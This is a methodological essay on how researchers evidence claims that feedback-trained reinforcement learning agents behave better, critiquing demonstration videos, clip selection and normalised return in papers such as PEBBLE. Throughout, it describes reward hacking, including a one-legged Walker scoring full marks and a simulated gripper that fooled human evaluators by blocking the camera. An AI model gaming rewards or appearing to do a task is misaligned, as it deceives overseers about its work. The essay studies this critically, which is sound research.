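# Evidentiary standards for claims that a feedback method produces better behaved agents

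## What the claim says and how the agents are trained

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after every step, and learns to act in ways that increase the reward. Ordinarily an engineer writes the rule that computes the reward. A feedback method replaces that rule with judgements of the agent's behaviour, usually a person's choice between two short clips of it. Researchers who propose feedback methods often claim that the resulting agents behave better, in that they walk more naturally, avoid exploiting loopholes in a badly written reward, or do what people meant.

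*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) makes a typical claim about the Walker, a simulated body with a torso and two legs. When trained on the test environment's hand-written reward, the Walker learned to move on one leg and still earned the maximum score. After 200 comparisons by a human, it walked on both legs. Lee and colleagues wrote that this "clearly shows the advantage" of having a human in the loop.

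The hand-written reward comes from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of standard test tasks for comparing learning algorithms. For the walking task, it combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. No term measures leg use, so a one-legged gait that keeps the torso up and moving can score as well as any other. This is usually called reward hacking, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as agents exploiting loopholes in a reward to reach undesired outcomes while still scoring highly. The survey counts avoiding it among the main reasons for learning from feedback.

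### The training loop

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups that independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later. *PEBBLE* builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind.

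Some vocabulary makes the loop easier to follow. The policy is the trained rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A rollout is one episode of a policy acting in its environment. A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure, from a randomly initialised network to a final policy, and a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in it. "Ten seeds" therefore means ten training runs. (A seed fixes only the randomness inside the software. It has no hold over what a human teacher answers.)

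Within a training run, the procedure goes round like this:

1. The policy acts, more or less at random to begin with, and the program records the rollouts.
2. The program cuts clips from the rollouts and picks pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. They trained three reward models side by side and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most, as a rough guess at which answers would be most informative. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.
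3. A teacher compares the two clips and answers left, right, tie or can't tell. A tie counts half for each clip, and the program discards a can't-tell. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair.
4. The program fits the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to what the agent observes and does at each step, so that its numbers agree as well as possible with all the answers so far.
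5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this learned reward as it can.

Then the policy acts again, and the teacher sees clips of whatever the policy has learned since. In practice the steps run at the same time and feed into one another.

Repeating the cycle of feedback and training matters a good deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task, and maximising that part led to some bizarre behaviour. In the tennis-like video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, explains that this happens because the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, and the reward model has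 to extrapolate to situations that no teacher has judged. Agents trained with a feedback method can therefore also engage in reward hacking, by exploiting errors in the learned reward.

Step 4 needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the learned reward over every step of clip A and write the total as $R_A$; do the same for clip B. The model then gives the probability that the teacher prefers A:

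$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose the totals are 3 for A and 2 for B. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, so the probability that the teacher picks A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers to make the teachers' answers as probable as possible. Each answer adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the teacher picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the teacher picks B, it is 1.31, and the fitting procedure moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. They also assumed that a teacher answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the probability of any answer to 95 per cent.

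Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, states more generally that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. The learned reward has no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards over the episode. In the Control Suite, each step earns between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. But a feedback-trained agent has two returns. One comes from the learned reward and the other from the benchmark reward, the hand-written one supplied with the environment, which papers often call the "true" or "ground-truth" reward. If one training run has a learned return of 700 and another has 500, we can't tell which agent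 is better, because each run fitted its own reward model on its own scale. Comparing agents therefore requires a measure that is independent of the learned rewards. The benchmark reward is the obvious candidate, though for the Walker it is the reward that Lee and colleagues criticized.

### What a behaviour claim asserts

The claim "training on human feedback produces agents that walk more naturally" has five parts, and the evidence can be good for one part and missing for another.

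A claim that an agent is better behaved has to rest on some property of its conduct. Lee and colleagues define "natural" as using both legs, which anyone can check. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the joint work, compares two backflips by their elegance, which is harder to check because viewers can disagree about it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. A second version, trained on a reward the team had spent two hours writing, also managed a backflip, but the flip was "a lot less elegant."

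The judgements also have to favour the property. When Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to train a similar Walker, they told the contractors to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to settle near-ties by how high the centre was. The instructions didn't mention legs, so an agent trained on those answers would have no particular reason to use both. Learning from comparisons doesn't inherently favour a natural gait, and the two-legged Walker's gait presumably reflects its teachers' taste as much as the algorithm.

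A claim about a training method is a claim about a population of training runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies. The agents that an algorithm produces differ because they start from different random networks and then have different experiences. For feedback methods, a full description of the population should include the software settings, the number of comparisons, the length of the clips, who the teachers were and what instructions they had. Training with different teachers may well produce a different population.

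"More naturally" also needs a stated comparison method. In the backflip case, the comparison was with one reward function. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, joint effort and backward movement, and it had no term for landing well. Somebody might have added one with another afternoon's work. Comparing feedback with a two-hour attempt is fair for OpenAI's main point, which was convenience, but it is a poor basis for saying that feedback gives better backflips than written rewards do.

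Test results also depend on the conditions of testing. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to drive level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro, where the normal aim is to overtake them. It did so for a substantial part of the episode but had trouble when the background changed. A tester who saw only one background would have reported a better result. Starting positions matter for the same reason, and Tassa and colleagues vary the starting state in every task so that an agent cannot pass by repeating a memorised routine. Results also depend on the length of the rollout and on whether the tester uses the last policy of a training run or the best one.

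The verb "produces" makes the claim causal. It means that the feedback, rather than some other difference between the two agents, led to the better behavior. Christiano and colleagues used robot tasks whose standard versions end an episode when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn something about falling from that alone. They removed the early endings so that the comparisons would be the agent's only guidance. *PEBBLE* has its agents explore on their own before the first question to a teacher, so comparing one of them with an agent that skipped the exploration would not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the exploration.

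Even with all five parts in place, papers tend not to distinguish three claims of very different strength: that this agent did something once, that this agent does it reliably, and that this method produces agents that do it reliably. One rollout is enough to show the first, and a video of it is sufficient proof. To show the second, a researcher has to freeze the policy and observe many rollouts. The third requires many training runs, because each run produces only one agent, no matter how many of its rollouts are observed.

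In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measured variation between training runs separately from variation between rollouts of a finished policy. For their simulated-body tasks, they carried out 30 training runs per algorithm and task, then 30 rollouts of each final policy. This gave them 900 rollouts from 30 separately trained agents. If all 900 had come from one policy, they would have learned a lot about that policy but very little about the algorithm that trained it. The two algorithms with the best median performance were relatively inconsistent from one rollout of a finished policy to the next.

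The wording of the feedback papers shifts freely between these levels. Christiano and colleagues write that their agent learned to do backflips "consistently", which is a claim about many rollouts of one agent. Lee and colleagues show stills of a Walker on two legs and draw a conclusion about human-in-the-loop training in general. Patterson and colleagues accept demonstrations as a way to show what is possible, but the harm comes when readers mistake a demonstration for a scientific study.

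### Two modes of evaluation

Christiano and colleagues were explicit about how they meant to judge their own method, and they set out two modes.

The quantitative mode applies when the reward behind the preferences is known. If the teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total reward under some function $r$, an agent that has learned the teacher's preferences should earn a high return under $r$, ideally close to what it would have earned by training on $r$ directly. Researchers usually hide the benchmark reward from the agent and have a scripted teacher, a program with access to that reward, compare the clips. Measuring the agent's return then takes little time or effort, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement.

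The qualitative mode is for when there is no such reward, which Christiano and colleagues call "the situation where our approach would be practically useful". The researchers start from a goal in ordinary language, ask a human to judge clips by how well they fulfil it, and then present videos of the agent's attempts.

That parenthesis follows from the method's purpose. If a reward function already captures what people want, an engineer can train on it and has little need of a teacher, except perhaps to speed up learning, since human answers sometimes guide an agent better than the written reward does. Feedback is worth collecting when nobody can write the reward down, or when the written reward leaves something out, as with the Walker's legs. In those cases, researchers have no reliable reward function for computing the agent's return. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods,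 gives this as its reason for using simulated teachers, since researchers have no access to the reward function behind real people's answers.

The quantitative results therefore come from tasks that don't need the method, while the evidence for tasks that do need it is video. The quantitative results are still some evidence about the second kind of task, because a method that can't recover a known reward from clean answers is unlikely to recover an unknown one from a person's answers. But success with a known reward only shows that the method works when preferences come from a reward function the model can represent. It doesn't show that people's preferences about gaits come from such a function, or that the agent will end up with the gait they had in mind. For the Walker, the score is misleading, because a two-legged agent can at best tie a one-legged agent that has the maximum score.

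A weakness of the qualitative mode is that the final judge may see no more than the teacher saw. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A video from the same angle would have fooled the reader as well as the teacher.

The amount of evidence also differs between the modes. Christiano and colleagues averaged their scripted-teacher results over five training runs on the robot tasks and three on the video games, but reported a single run per task with human teachers. They gave the feedback themselves for the new behaviours (the backflip, a two-legged robot moving forward on one leg, and driving level with other cars in Enduro) and supplied videos. Lee and colleagues reported ten runs per benchmark result, and also acted as the human teachers for the Walker and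 for their own new behaviours.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still uses this division. It trains agents on the conflicting preferences of several teachers. The main experiments use scripted teachers, with the stated aim of "enabling quantitative evaluation", and average results over five seeds. In the human experiment, the authors themselves played the teachers and made 200 comparisons each, one preferring speed and the other calm, low-effort motion. They report the result by describing the gaits, with "long, bounding strides" from one teacher's preferences and a low crouch from the other's. They call this a proof of concept and say the next step is a larger study with independent participants.

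## Videos and still frames as evidence

When no written reward describes a behaviour, researchers usually publish a short video of it and print a row of still frames from the video. Most of these videos show the same few simulated bodies. The Hopper is a single jointed leg that moves by jumping, the Half-Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and the Quadruped walks on four legs.

### The demonstrations

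Christiano and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of evidence with a backflip, a one-legged run and Enduro driving. Their Hopper learned to land upright after each backflip and then do another. The backflip and the one-legged run each took less than an hour of the researchers' time, and the Enduro agent trained on 4 million frames of play. Lee and colleagues later trained the two-legged Walker and taught a cart to swing a pole, the Quadruped to wave a front leg and the Hopper to backflip.

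Later papers showed harder flips. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual reward model, which scores each step on its own, with one that also uses the preceding steps. Such a model can in principle track how many times a body has turned. The paper's Hopper did a double backflip, and the project's website shows a triple. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which the teacher sorts clips into groups and compares whole groups at once. They spent 34 to 40 minutes on each of their three behaviours.

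| Behaviour | Work | Comparisons | What the authors report about reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, repeated backflips | Christiano and colleagues | 900 | "consistently" |
| Half-Cheetah, moving on one leg | Christiano and colleagues | 800 | nothing |
| Enduro, level with other cars | Christiano and colleagues | about 1,300 | works for much of the episode, trouble with new backgrounds |
| Cart, swinging a pole | Lee and colleagues | 50 | also taught in the opposite direction |
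| Quadruped, waving a front leg | Lee and colleagues | 200 | also taught with other legs |
| Hopper, backflip | Lee and colleagues | 50 | nothing |
| Walker, walking on both legs | Lee and colleagues | 200 | nothing |
| Hopper, double backflip | Kim and colleagues | 300 | an agent with the usual kind of reward model "fails to learn it" |
| Half-Cheetah, standing up | Kompatscher and colleagues | 601 | nothing |
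| Walker, the splits | Kompatscher and colleagues | 616 | nothing |
| Hopper, double backflip | Kompatscher and colleagues | 1,032 | nothing |

The authors did all the teaching themselves. None of the four papers reports how many training runs went into these demonstrations, how many rollouts the authors watched or how many failed.

Researchers do report the number of training runs when they have a score to average. Kim and colleagues used eight training runs for each benchmark result and tested the policies on 10 to 100 rollouts, depending on the task. Kompatscher and colleagues used five runs per setting in a study with scripted teachers, and reported that harder tasks, such as getting the Walker to run, sometimes went unsolved. So training runs do fail on the same bodies that appear in the demonstrations. We don't know how many runs, if any, failed before the Walker did the splits.

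Descriptions of a demonstration can also overstate what it showed. Announcing its work with OpenAI, DeepMind (2017) wrote that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and gave backflips as an example of what the system could learn. In the paper, the backflip took "less than an hour", and the people who had built the system gave the feedback.

The missing counts also make the comparison totals hard to interpret. If a method succeeds in one training run out of ten, a researcher should expect to go through ten runs to get one good clip. At 50 comparisons a run, that is 500 comparisons, so the drop from 900 to 50 for a backflip may overstate the saving. PEBBLE probably does need less feedback than the earlier method, but the evidence for that is its scripted-teacher results, with ten runs each, rather than the backflip.

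### What a clip proves

If somebody doubts that an hour of comparisons can teach a simulated leg to flip at all, a clip settles the matter.

It leaves open how often the behaviour happens, and the answer could be "rarely". If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of rollouts and a researcher looks through $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one example is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

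Suppose a policy flips in 10 per cent of its rollouts and the researcher watches 20. The chance that none of them contains a flip is $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12, so the chance of getting a clip to publish is 0.88.

The same clip can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the researcher chose it. Suppose a good policy flips in 90 per cent of rollouts and a poor one in 10 per cent. If the researcher shows a single rollout picked at random, a flip is nine times as likely under the good policy. If the researcher watches 20 rollouts and shows the best, the probability of showing a flip is almost 1 under the good policy and 0.88 under the poor one, so a flip is only 1.14 times as likely under the good policy.

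Choosing among training runs makes this worse. Suppose one run in five yields a policy that can flip, and that policy flips in a tenth of its rollouts. Flips then occur in only 2 per cent of all rollouts, but a team that does ten runs and watches 20 rollouts from each has an 86 per cent chance of recording at least one. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people tend to adjust a system until it works and then film it.

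Even without any selection, one success is thin evidence. If a team does only one training run and it works, the standard exact 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 0.025 to 1, so the method might work every time or only one time in forty. The interval leaves out only those rates at which a single run would succeed less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

The same calculation applies to failures. When Kim and colleagues write that the agent with the usual reward model "fails to learn" the double backflip, they are claiming that a method can't do something, which no clip can prove. One failed run gives an interval from 0 to 0.975 for the success rate. One success for the new method and one failure for the old would be compatible with both working half the time. Kim and colleagues may well have tried more than once, and they have a decent argument on their side, since a reward model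 that scores one step at a time has no direct way of counting turns. But their claim then rests mostly on that argument rather than on the clip.

The Walker comparison in *PEBBLE* has the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues print five frames of the Walker walking on two legs above five frames of it walking on one. The lower row proves that the benchmark reward can give full marks to a one-legged gait, since one agent is enough to show this. The upper row proves that 200 comparisons can lead to a two-legged gait.

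The conclusion that the result "clearly shows the advantage" of human feedback is a claim about how often each method produces each gait, and the frames are much weaker evidence for that. Suppose both methods produced two-legged walkers in half of their training runs, so that feedback made no difference. Picking one run from each at random would give the published contrast a quarter of the time, and picking the most striking run from ten on each side would give it 99.8 per cent of the time. Nothing in the paper suggests that Lee and colleagues picked runs this way, and it would be odd if a teacher who kept choosing two-legged clips had no effect. Still, the pair of frames also lacks the comparison conditions needed to attribute the difference to feedback, and "shows that it can be done" would have been a better summary than "clearly shows the advantage".

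Their leg-waving demonstration is better evidence, although it gets less attention. They taught the same body to wave different legs, and the cart to spin its pole in either direction. A policy might wave a leg by luck, but it is less likely that luck would produce the leg the teacher intended in several runs. Each variation is another training run that ended as the teacher wanted. The demonstration would have been a small experiment if they had also reported how many runs did not.

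### What the camera leaves out

A clip can also mislead viewers about what happened in it. In one OpenAI simulation, a gripper only appeared to hold its object. Presumably the evaluators preferred clips in which the gripper blocked the camera's view, the reward model learned to score those clips highly, and the policy learned to keep the gripper in the way. To fix this, OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

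Readers of a paper usually see the agent from the same angle as the teacher did, and training pushes the policy towards whatever looks right from that angle. Footage from a second camera angle is an easy way to check whether the behavior is what it appears to be. In a simulator, the researcher can also look up whether a robot's fingers are touching the object.

A video is poor evidence for any claim about gentleness or effort, because no camera angle shows force or energy use. A gait can look relaxed while the motors strain. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), who trained drones to fly loops, point out that a human judge can see the shape of a flight path but not the energy it takes. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from their robot tasks because a person watching a clip can't see forces.

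Still frames leave out even more than video does. Five frames of the Walker are enough to show that both legs carry weight at some point, but they could miss a limp. If six evenly spaced frames cover two full turns of a backflip, the body rotates 144 degrees backwards between frames, but the same six orientations would also fit a body turning forwards by 216 degrees each time. The reader needs the video or the caption to know which way the body turned.

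### The case for showing videos

Christiano and colleagues defend their use of videos by arguing that behaviour can only be evaluated qualitatively when there is no reward function. Without a reward function there is no score to report, but people can still measure the behaviour. Anyone who can recognise a backflip can watch 50 rollouts and count how many contain one, and someone with a stopwatch could have measured how long the Enduro agent stayed level with the other cars.

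A better defence of clips is that viewers notice things nobody thought to measure. A few frames revealed what was wrong with the one-legged Walker, which a researcher looking only at its returns would have reported as a success. Clips are most convincing when they show failures like this one, because a single example proves that something can go wrong. For the same reason, OpenAI didn't need a success rate to make its point about the gripper.

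A long, unbroken shot of the Hopper repeatedly flipping and landing upright is better evidence than a shot of one flip, because a policy that flips by luck is unlikely to do it five times in a row. But the repetitions all come from one rollout of one policy, so they are weak evidence of what another training run would produce.

### Rules for choosing clips

*Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020) recommends recording every trial and, if possible, making all the footage available alongside the short video. If the video shows only successes, it should state how many trials it took to get them. The paper's cautionary example is a video by the authors' own collaborators that gave a wrong impression of how robust the robot was.

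*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) adds that researchers should describe common and surprising failures, with pictures and the frequency of each. Its example is six policies that learned to handle a bowl from the same data. One missed the bowl nine times, and three never missed it. A video of any one policy would have misled viewers about some of the others.

For feedback methods, this advice comes down to a few rules, which the researcher should settle before watching anything:

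- Show a clip from every training run, including the runs that went wrong.
- Pick the rollout from each run with a random number.
- Leave failures in, and give the number of rollouts and failures next to the video.
- Fix the camera and the length of the clip in advance, and include an angle that the teachers didn't have.

Ten runs, shown for ten seconds each, make a video of less than two minutes. If all ten randomly chosen clips show a Walker on two legs, the 95 per cent interval for how often the method produces that gait runs from 0.69 to 1, compared with 0.025 to 1 for a single clip. If only seven do, viewers also see the three in which it hops or is on its back. Blind rating guards against bias in the judging but not in the choice of videos. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), for example, 20 volunteers compared two videos of a jumping humanoid, shown in random order.

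Judging by four of them, feedback papers from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have taken this up. Merk and colleagues do state their rule for choosing what to show, which is to their credit, but the rule is close to the least informative one available. They show the highest-reward rollout for each of four ways of training the drone. The drone completes its loops under all four, in the simulator and in photographs of real flights. Yet over three training runs in the simulator, the average best score was 239 for the older feedback method and 432 for the hand-written reward, and the paper notes that agents often got no further than half a flip. The pictures don't show these differences and failures. The paper also presents a new figure-of-eight manoeuvre, learned from human comparisons alone, but gives no success rate for it. In the loop experiment with a human teacher, the teacher chose which saved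 version of the policy to fly.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting anything. They compare a policy trained on the task reward alone with one that also had a reward learned from a person's choices. The pictures, which they call representative, show the second policy keeping further away from obstacles. But they took the pictures only from successful rollouts. A collision counts as a failure, so pictures meant to show how much room each policy leaves around obstacles exclude every rollout in which the robot hit one. The success rates in their table, 67.5 per cent for the first policy and 77.5 per cent for the second, are much better evidence because they take the failures into account.

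Kompatscher and colleagues don't explain how they chose the frames in their five-frame strips. Neither do Adikari and colleagues, but they print their frames on a common scale, so the length of a strip shows how far the agent travelled. They also state that their set of policies came from a single interactive run, which is enough to support a proof of concept.

The effort involved is a weak reason not to release every rollout. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) tested seven robot policies on 12 tabletop tasks and released all 3,118 rollouts, of which 73 per cent were failures. Each comes with three camera views and an operator's label of successful, suboptimal or failure. Their policies learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons, but that makes no difference to the filming. They used physical arms and needed a person to label every attempt, whereas a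 simulator can record its rollouts overnight unattended.

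## Cumulative reward as a measure of behaviour

In simulated control, papers on feedback methods usually report return as well as videos. Researchers then score the agent with the same reward that the scripted teacher used to give feedback during training.

### Normalised return

A return of 700 can be good on one task and poor on another, so *B-Pref* divides it by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves on the same task:

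$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of agents trained on feedback}}{\text{average return of agents trained on the benchmark reward}}$$

A normalised return of 1 means that agents trained on feedback earn as much benchmark reward, on average, as agents that received that reward at every step. In a Walker test by Merk and colleagues, agents trained on the benchmark reward reached an average best score of 930.7. With 1,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher, agents reached 719.0 using the older feedback method and 815.1 using the new one, which gives normalised returns of 0.77 and 0.88.

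A value of 1 means that an agent's return matches that of the agents in the denominator, which may themselves perform poorly. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used answers from a crowd of people to train Walkers to stand, walk and run. After one round of feedback and 20,000 further training steps, the agents learning to run had a normalised return of 1.01. At that stage their behaviour was still mostly unstructured, and the agents in the denominator had received just as little training.

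Values above 1 can also be real. When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 1,400 scripted comparisons, the robots did slightly better than those trained on the reward itself. They guessed that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

Papers also differ in which part of training they measure. *B-Pref* compares agents at the end of training, whereas Metcalf and colleagues average the ratio over all of training, so a slow learner gets a lower score even if it catches up. Their walking agents trained with a scripted teacher score 0.77 by that measure, but 0.91 if we count only the steps after the last round of feedback.

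### PEBBLE's benchmark results

The benchmark experiments in *PEBBLE* are about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. Lee and colleagues trained the Half-Cheetah to run and the Walker and Quadruped to walk, with ten training runs per condition. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE's agents reached the same return as agents trained on the benchmark reward with soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm PEBBLE uses to train its policies.

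Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Christiano's method, which they rebuilt on a newer algorithm called PPO. Even with up to 2,100 comparisons, the rebuilt method did worse than PPO trained on the reward. Lee and colleagues were right to compare each feedback method with its own underlying algorithm, because otherwise the effect of a better learning algorithm could be mistaken for better use of feedback. They also tested PEBBLE on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, where they counted successes instead of adding up reward, and it again matched agents trained on the reward.

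These results show that PEBBLE can recover a known reward from comparisons, in the sense that an agent trained on the learned reward earns about as much under the original reward as an agent trained on the original. This is an achievement, since 1,400 short answers replaced the reward that the other agents received at every step. The learned reward may still differ from the original, because many different reward functions would produce the same answers. *UBP2* (2026), which proposes another method of this kind, treats the learned reward as one of these functions.

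### Why a high return can't show that an agent avoids exploits

Lee and colleagues make a second claim, that PEBBLE can avoid reward exploitation. Their benchmark results can't support it, for reasons that don't depend on how many runs they did:

1. An agent exploits a reward when it scores highly and behaves badly. The Walker that moved on one leg and earned maximum scores is the standard example.
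2. If such agents exist, then a well-behaved agent and a badly behaved one can both have a high score on that reward.
3. A scripted teacher computes its answers from the same reward. Whatever the reward leaves out is missing from the answers too, so nothing in the feedback steers the agent away from the exploit.
4. A method that recovers the benchmark reward perfectly therefore recovers its loopholes as well. An agent that had learned the exploit would also have a normalised return of about 1.

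Suppose a teacher compares a clip of the Walker on one leg, which scores 49 points, with a clip of it on two legs, which scores 48. The teacher picks the one-legged clip every time. If both clips score 49, the simplest teacher in *B-Pref* picks whichever comes second. Neither answer contains any information about how many legs the Walker used.

Some of PEBBLE's ten benchmark Walkers may well have moved on one leg too, since they learned from the same reward and scored as well as agents trained on it directly. The learning curves would look the same. (An imperfect reward model might happen to miss the loophole, but the return wouldn't reveal that either.)

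The claim about exploitation therefore still depends on the pair of frame strips, although the benchmark results can easily make a reader more confident in it.

A high return is still useful as part of the evidence. A Walker that stands on both legs but goes nowhere hasn't usefully avoided an exploit, and its low return would show this. But return is a bad way to rank the agents that do move, because if an exploit earns points, an agent that gives it up will score lower than one that keeps it.

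One solution is to use two written rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a faulty proxy reward and generates the preferences from a separate ground-truth reward. A high return on the ground-truth reward is then evidence that the feedback corrected the proxy, because exploiting the proxy no longer guarantees a good score. This evidence covers only faults that appear as differences between the two functions. For example, if neither has a term for leg use, the experiment can't detect a one-legged gait.

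### Where the reward and the viewer disagree

The argument matters beyond the Walker, because other examples suggest that it is not rare for a benchmark reward to be a poor guide to behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues dropped the force penalties from their robot tasks, explaining that the original rewards were "not good representatives of human preferences". Those rewards included a term for effort, which viewers couldn't judge. The Walker has the opposite mismatch, because its reward has no term for leg use, which viewers can see.

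Removing the effort penalties from the reward made sense for the experiments, since an agent can't learn from a teacher's comparisons what the teacher can't see. But the resulting returns don't measure effort, so a robot that moves gently can have the same score as one that strains at every joint.

An agent can score well on a task without doing what the task's name describes. Metcalf and colleagues print an example of a Walker trained to walk with human feedback, but say its gait "is actually a run" because one frame shows both feet off the ground. In their example of running, it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground together, so the two gaits may even be reversed. The walking agents still did well by the paper's measure, with a normalised return of 0.80 over the last three-fifths of training, compared with 0.53 for the running agents. The frames show only one agent per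 task, so we can't tell how many of the ten training runs produced the wrong gait.

The benchmark reward makes this mistake easy. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), which uses the same tasks, describes the Walker's walking and running rewards as encouraging "some minimal forward velocity". Such a reward doesn't penalise an agent for going faster than the minimum. The Half-Cheetah's rewards similarly rise with speed up to 2 metres per second for walking and 10 for running, so a Half-Cheetah sprinting at 10 metres per second would get the full reward for walking.

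People can judge these other aspects of a gait when asked. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, has people compare Walkers separately on speed, stride, torso height, leg preference and resemblance to human movement. Only speed and torso height correspond to terms in the walking reward. The other three are much closer to what most people would mean by a natural walk.

### The drone study

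Merk and colleagues measured how often a hand-written reward agreed with human judgement. To train a drone to fly loops, they wrote a reward that favours movement around a target circle and penalises leaving the plane of the circle or sending jerky commands to the motors. The researcher who had designed the reward then compared 1,000 pairs of clips. Excluding ties, the clip the researcher preferred also had the higher reward in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

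The authors conclude that written rewards miss things viewers care about, such as smoothness and timing. That is probably part of the explanation, but 60.7 per cent may exaggerate the problem. They chose many of the pairs because their reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to include many close calls. The clips also lasted only 1.25 seconds. Under those conditions, a person could answer inconsistently even if they cared only about what the reward measures. Showing some pairs twice would have helped to separate the two explanations, since a judge who often contradicts their own answers can't agree closely with the reward either. With one judge, we also can't tell how typical these answers are.

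The paper's main result is that the new method reaches 88.4 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the written reward, against 55.2 per cent for the older method. Both percentages are normalised returns, calculated with the same reward that matched human judgement 60.7 per cent of the time. The feedback in that experiment also came from a scripted teacher that used this reward. The abstract cites the reward's low agreement with human judgement to argue that drones need human feedback, but relies on the same reward to show how well the method works.

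The comparison is a reasonable test of whether the new method learns more from 1,000 answers than the old one, though it is imprecise because each method had three training runs and the runs differed widely. It doesn't show that people prefer the new method's loops, because an agent can gain points under this reward by doing things that a viewer doesn't notice or would mark down.

The drone that learned from human answers is the one relevant to the paper's motivation, but it has no comparable score. Its successful flights show that the method can work with a person's answers. Merk and colleagues could have tested whether its loops were better by asking people outside the project to compare them with loops by the drone trained on the written reward. They list independent evaluators as future work, but to check how far different judges agree.

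### Equal returns, different conduct

Return can hide bad behaviour even when the reward has a term for it, because it is a sum and researchers usually report its average. Take two Walkers that both average 900 points out of 1,000:

| | Usual rollout | One rollout in 100 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Policy B | 909 | 9, after pitching forward onto its head | 900 |

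Policy B is slightly quicker than A but occasionally has a disastrous fall. A researcher who tests each policy on ten rollouts has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no falls, in which case B scores 909 and looks better than A. With 100 rollouts, the chance of seeing no falls is still 37 per cent.

Testing more rollouts would bring both averages close to 900, which still wouldn't separate the policies. The researcher would have to look at the lowest scores or count the falls. The size of a bad score also doesn't measure how bad the event was, because the worst possible step loses only one point. A Walker that thrashes violently for 20 steps and then recovers loses at most 20 points directly, and a Walker that is a little slow to start can lose as many. The score of 9 would be the same whether the fall was harmless or would have wrecked a real robot.

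Two agents with equal returns can also behave differently without either one failing. Under the walking reward, a Half-Cheetah that ambles at 2 metres per second and one that sprints at 10 would have equal returns in every rollout, so no statistic computed from the returns could tell them apart.

### What return is good for

Return measures whether an agent learned what its human teachers were told to look for if their instructions closely match the environment's reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which trains agents on human answers and scores them with the environment's reward, defends its scores on this basis. For the Hopper, for example, both the instructions and the reward emphasise speed and stability. But such a result is another case of recovering a known reward, and it isn't evidence about qualities that the instructions and the reward both leave out.

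Many papers study how efficiently an algorithm uses feedback, and return is a good measure of that. If two methods get the same number of comparisons from the same scripted teacher, the one whose agents earn more benchmark reward has made better use of the answers, provided that agents can't do well on the task without a useful reward. Whether the benchmark reward describes a nice gait matters little here, because both methods have the same target. *B-Pref* recommends repeating the comparison with different limits on the number of answers, which shows how much feedback each method needs.

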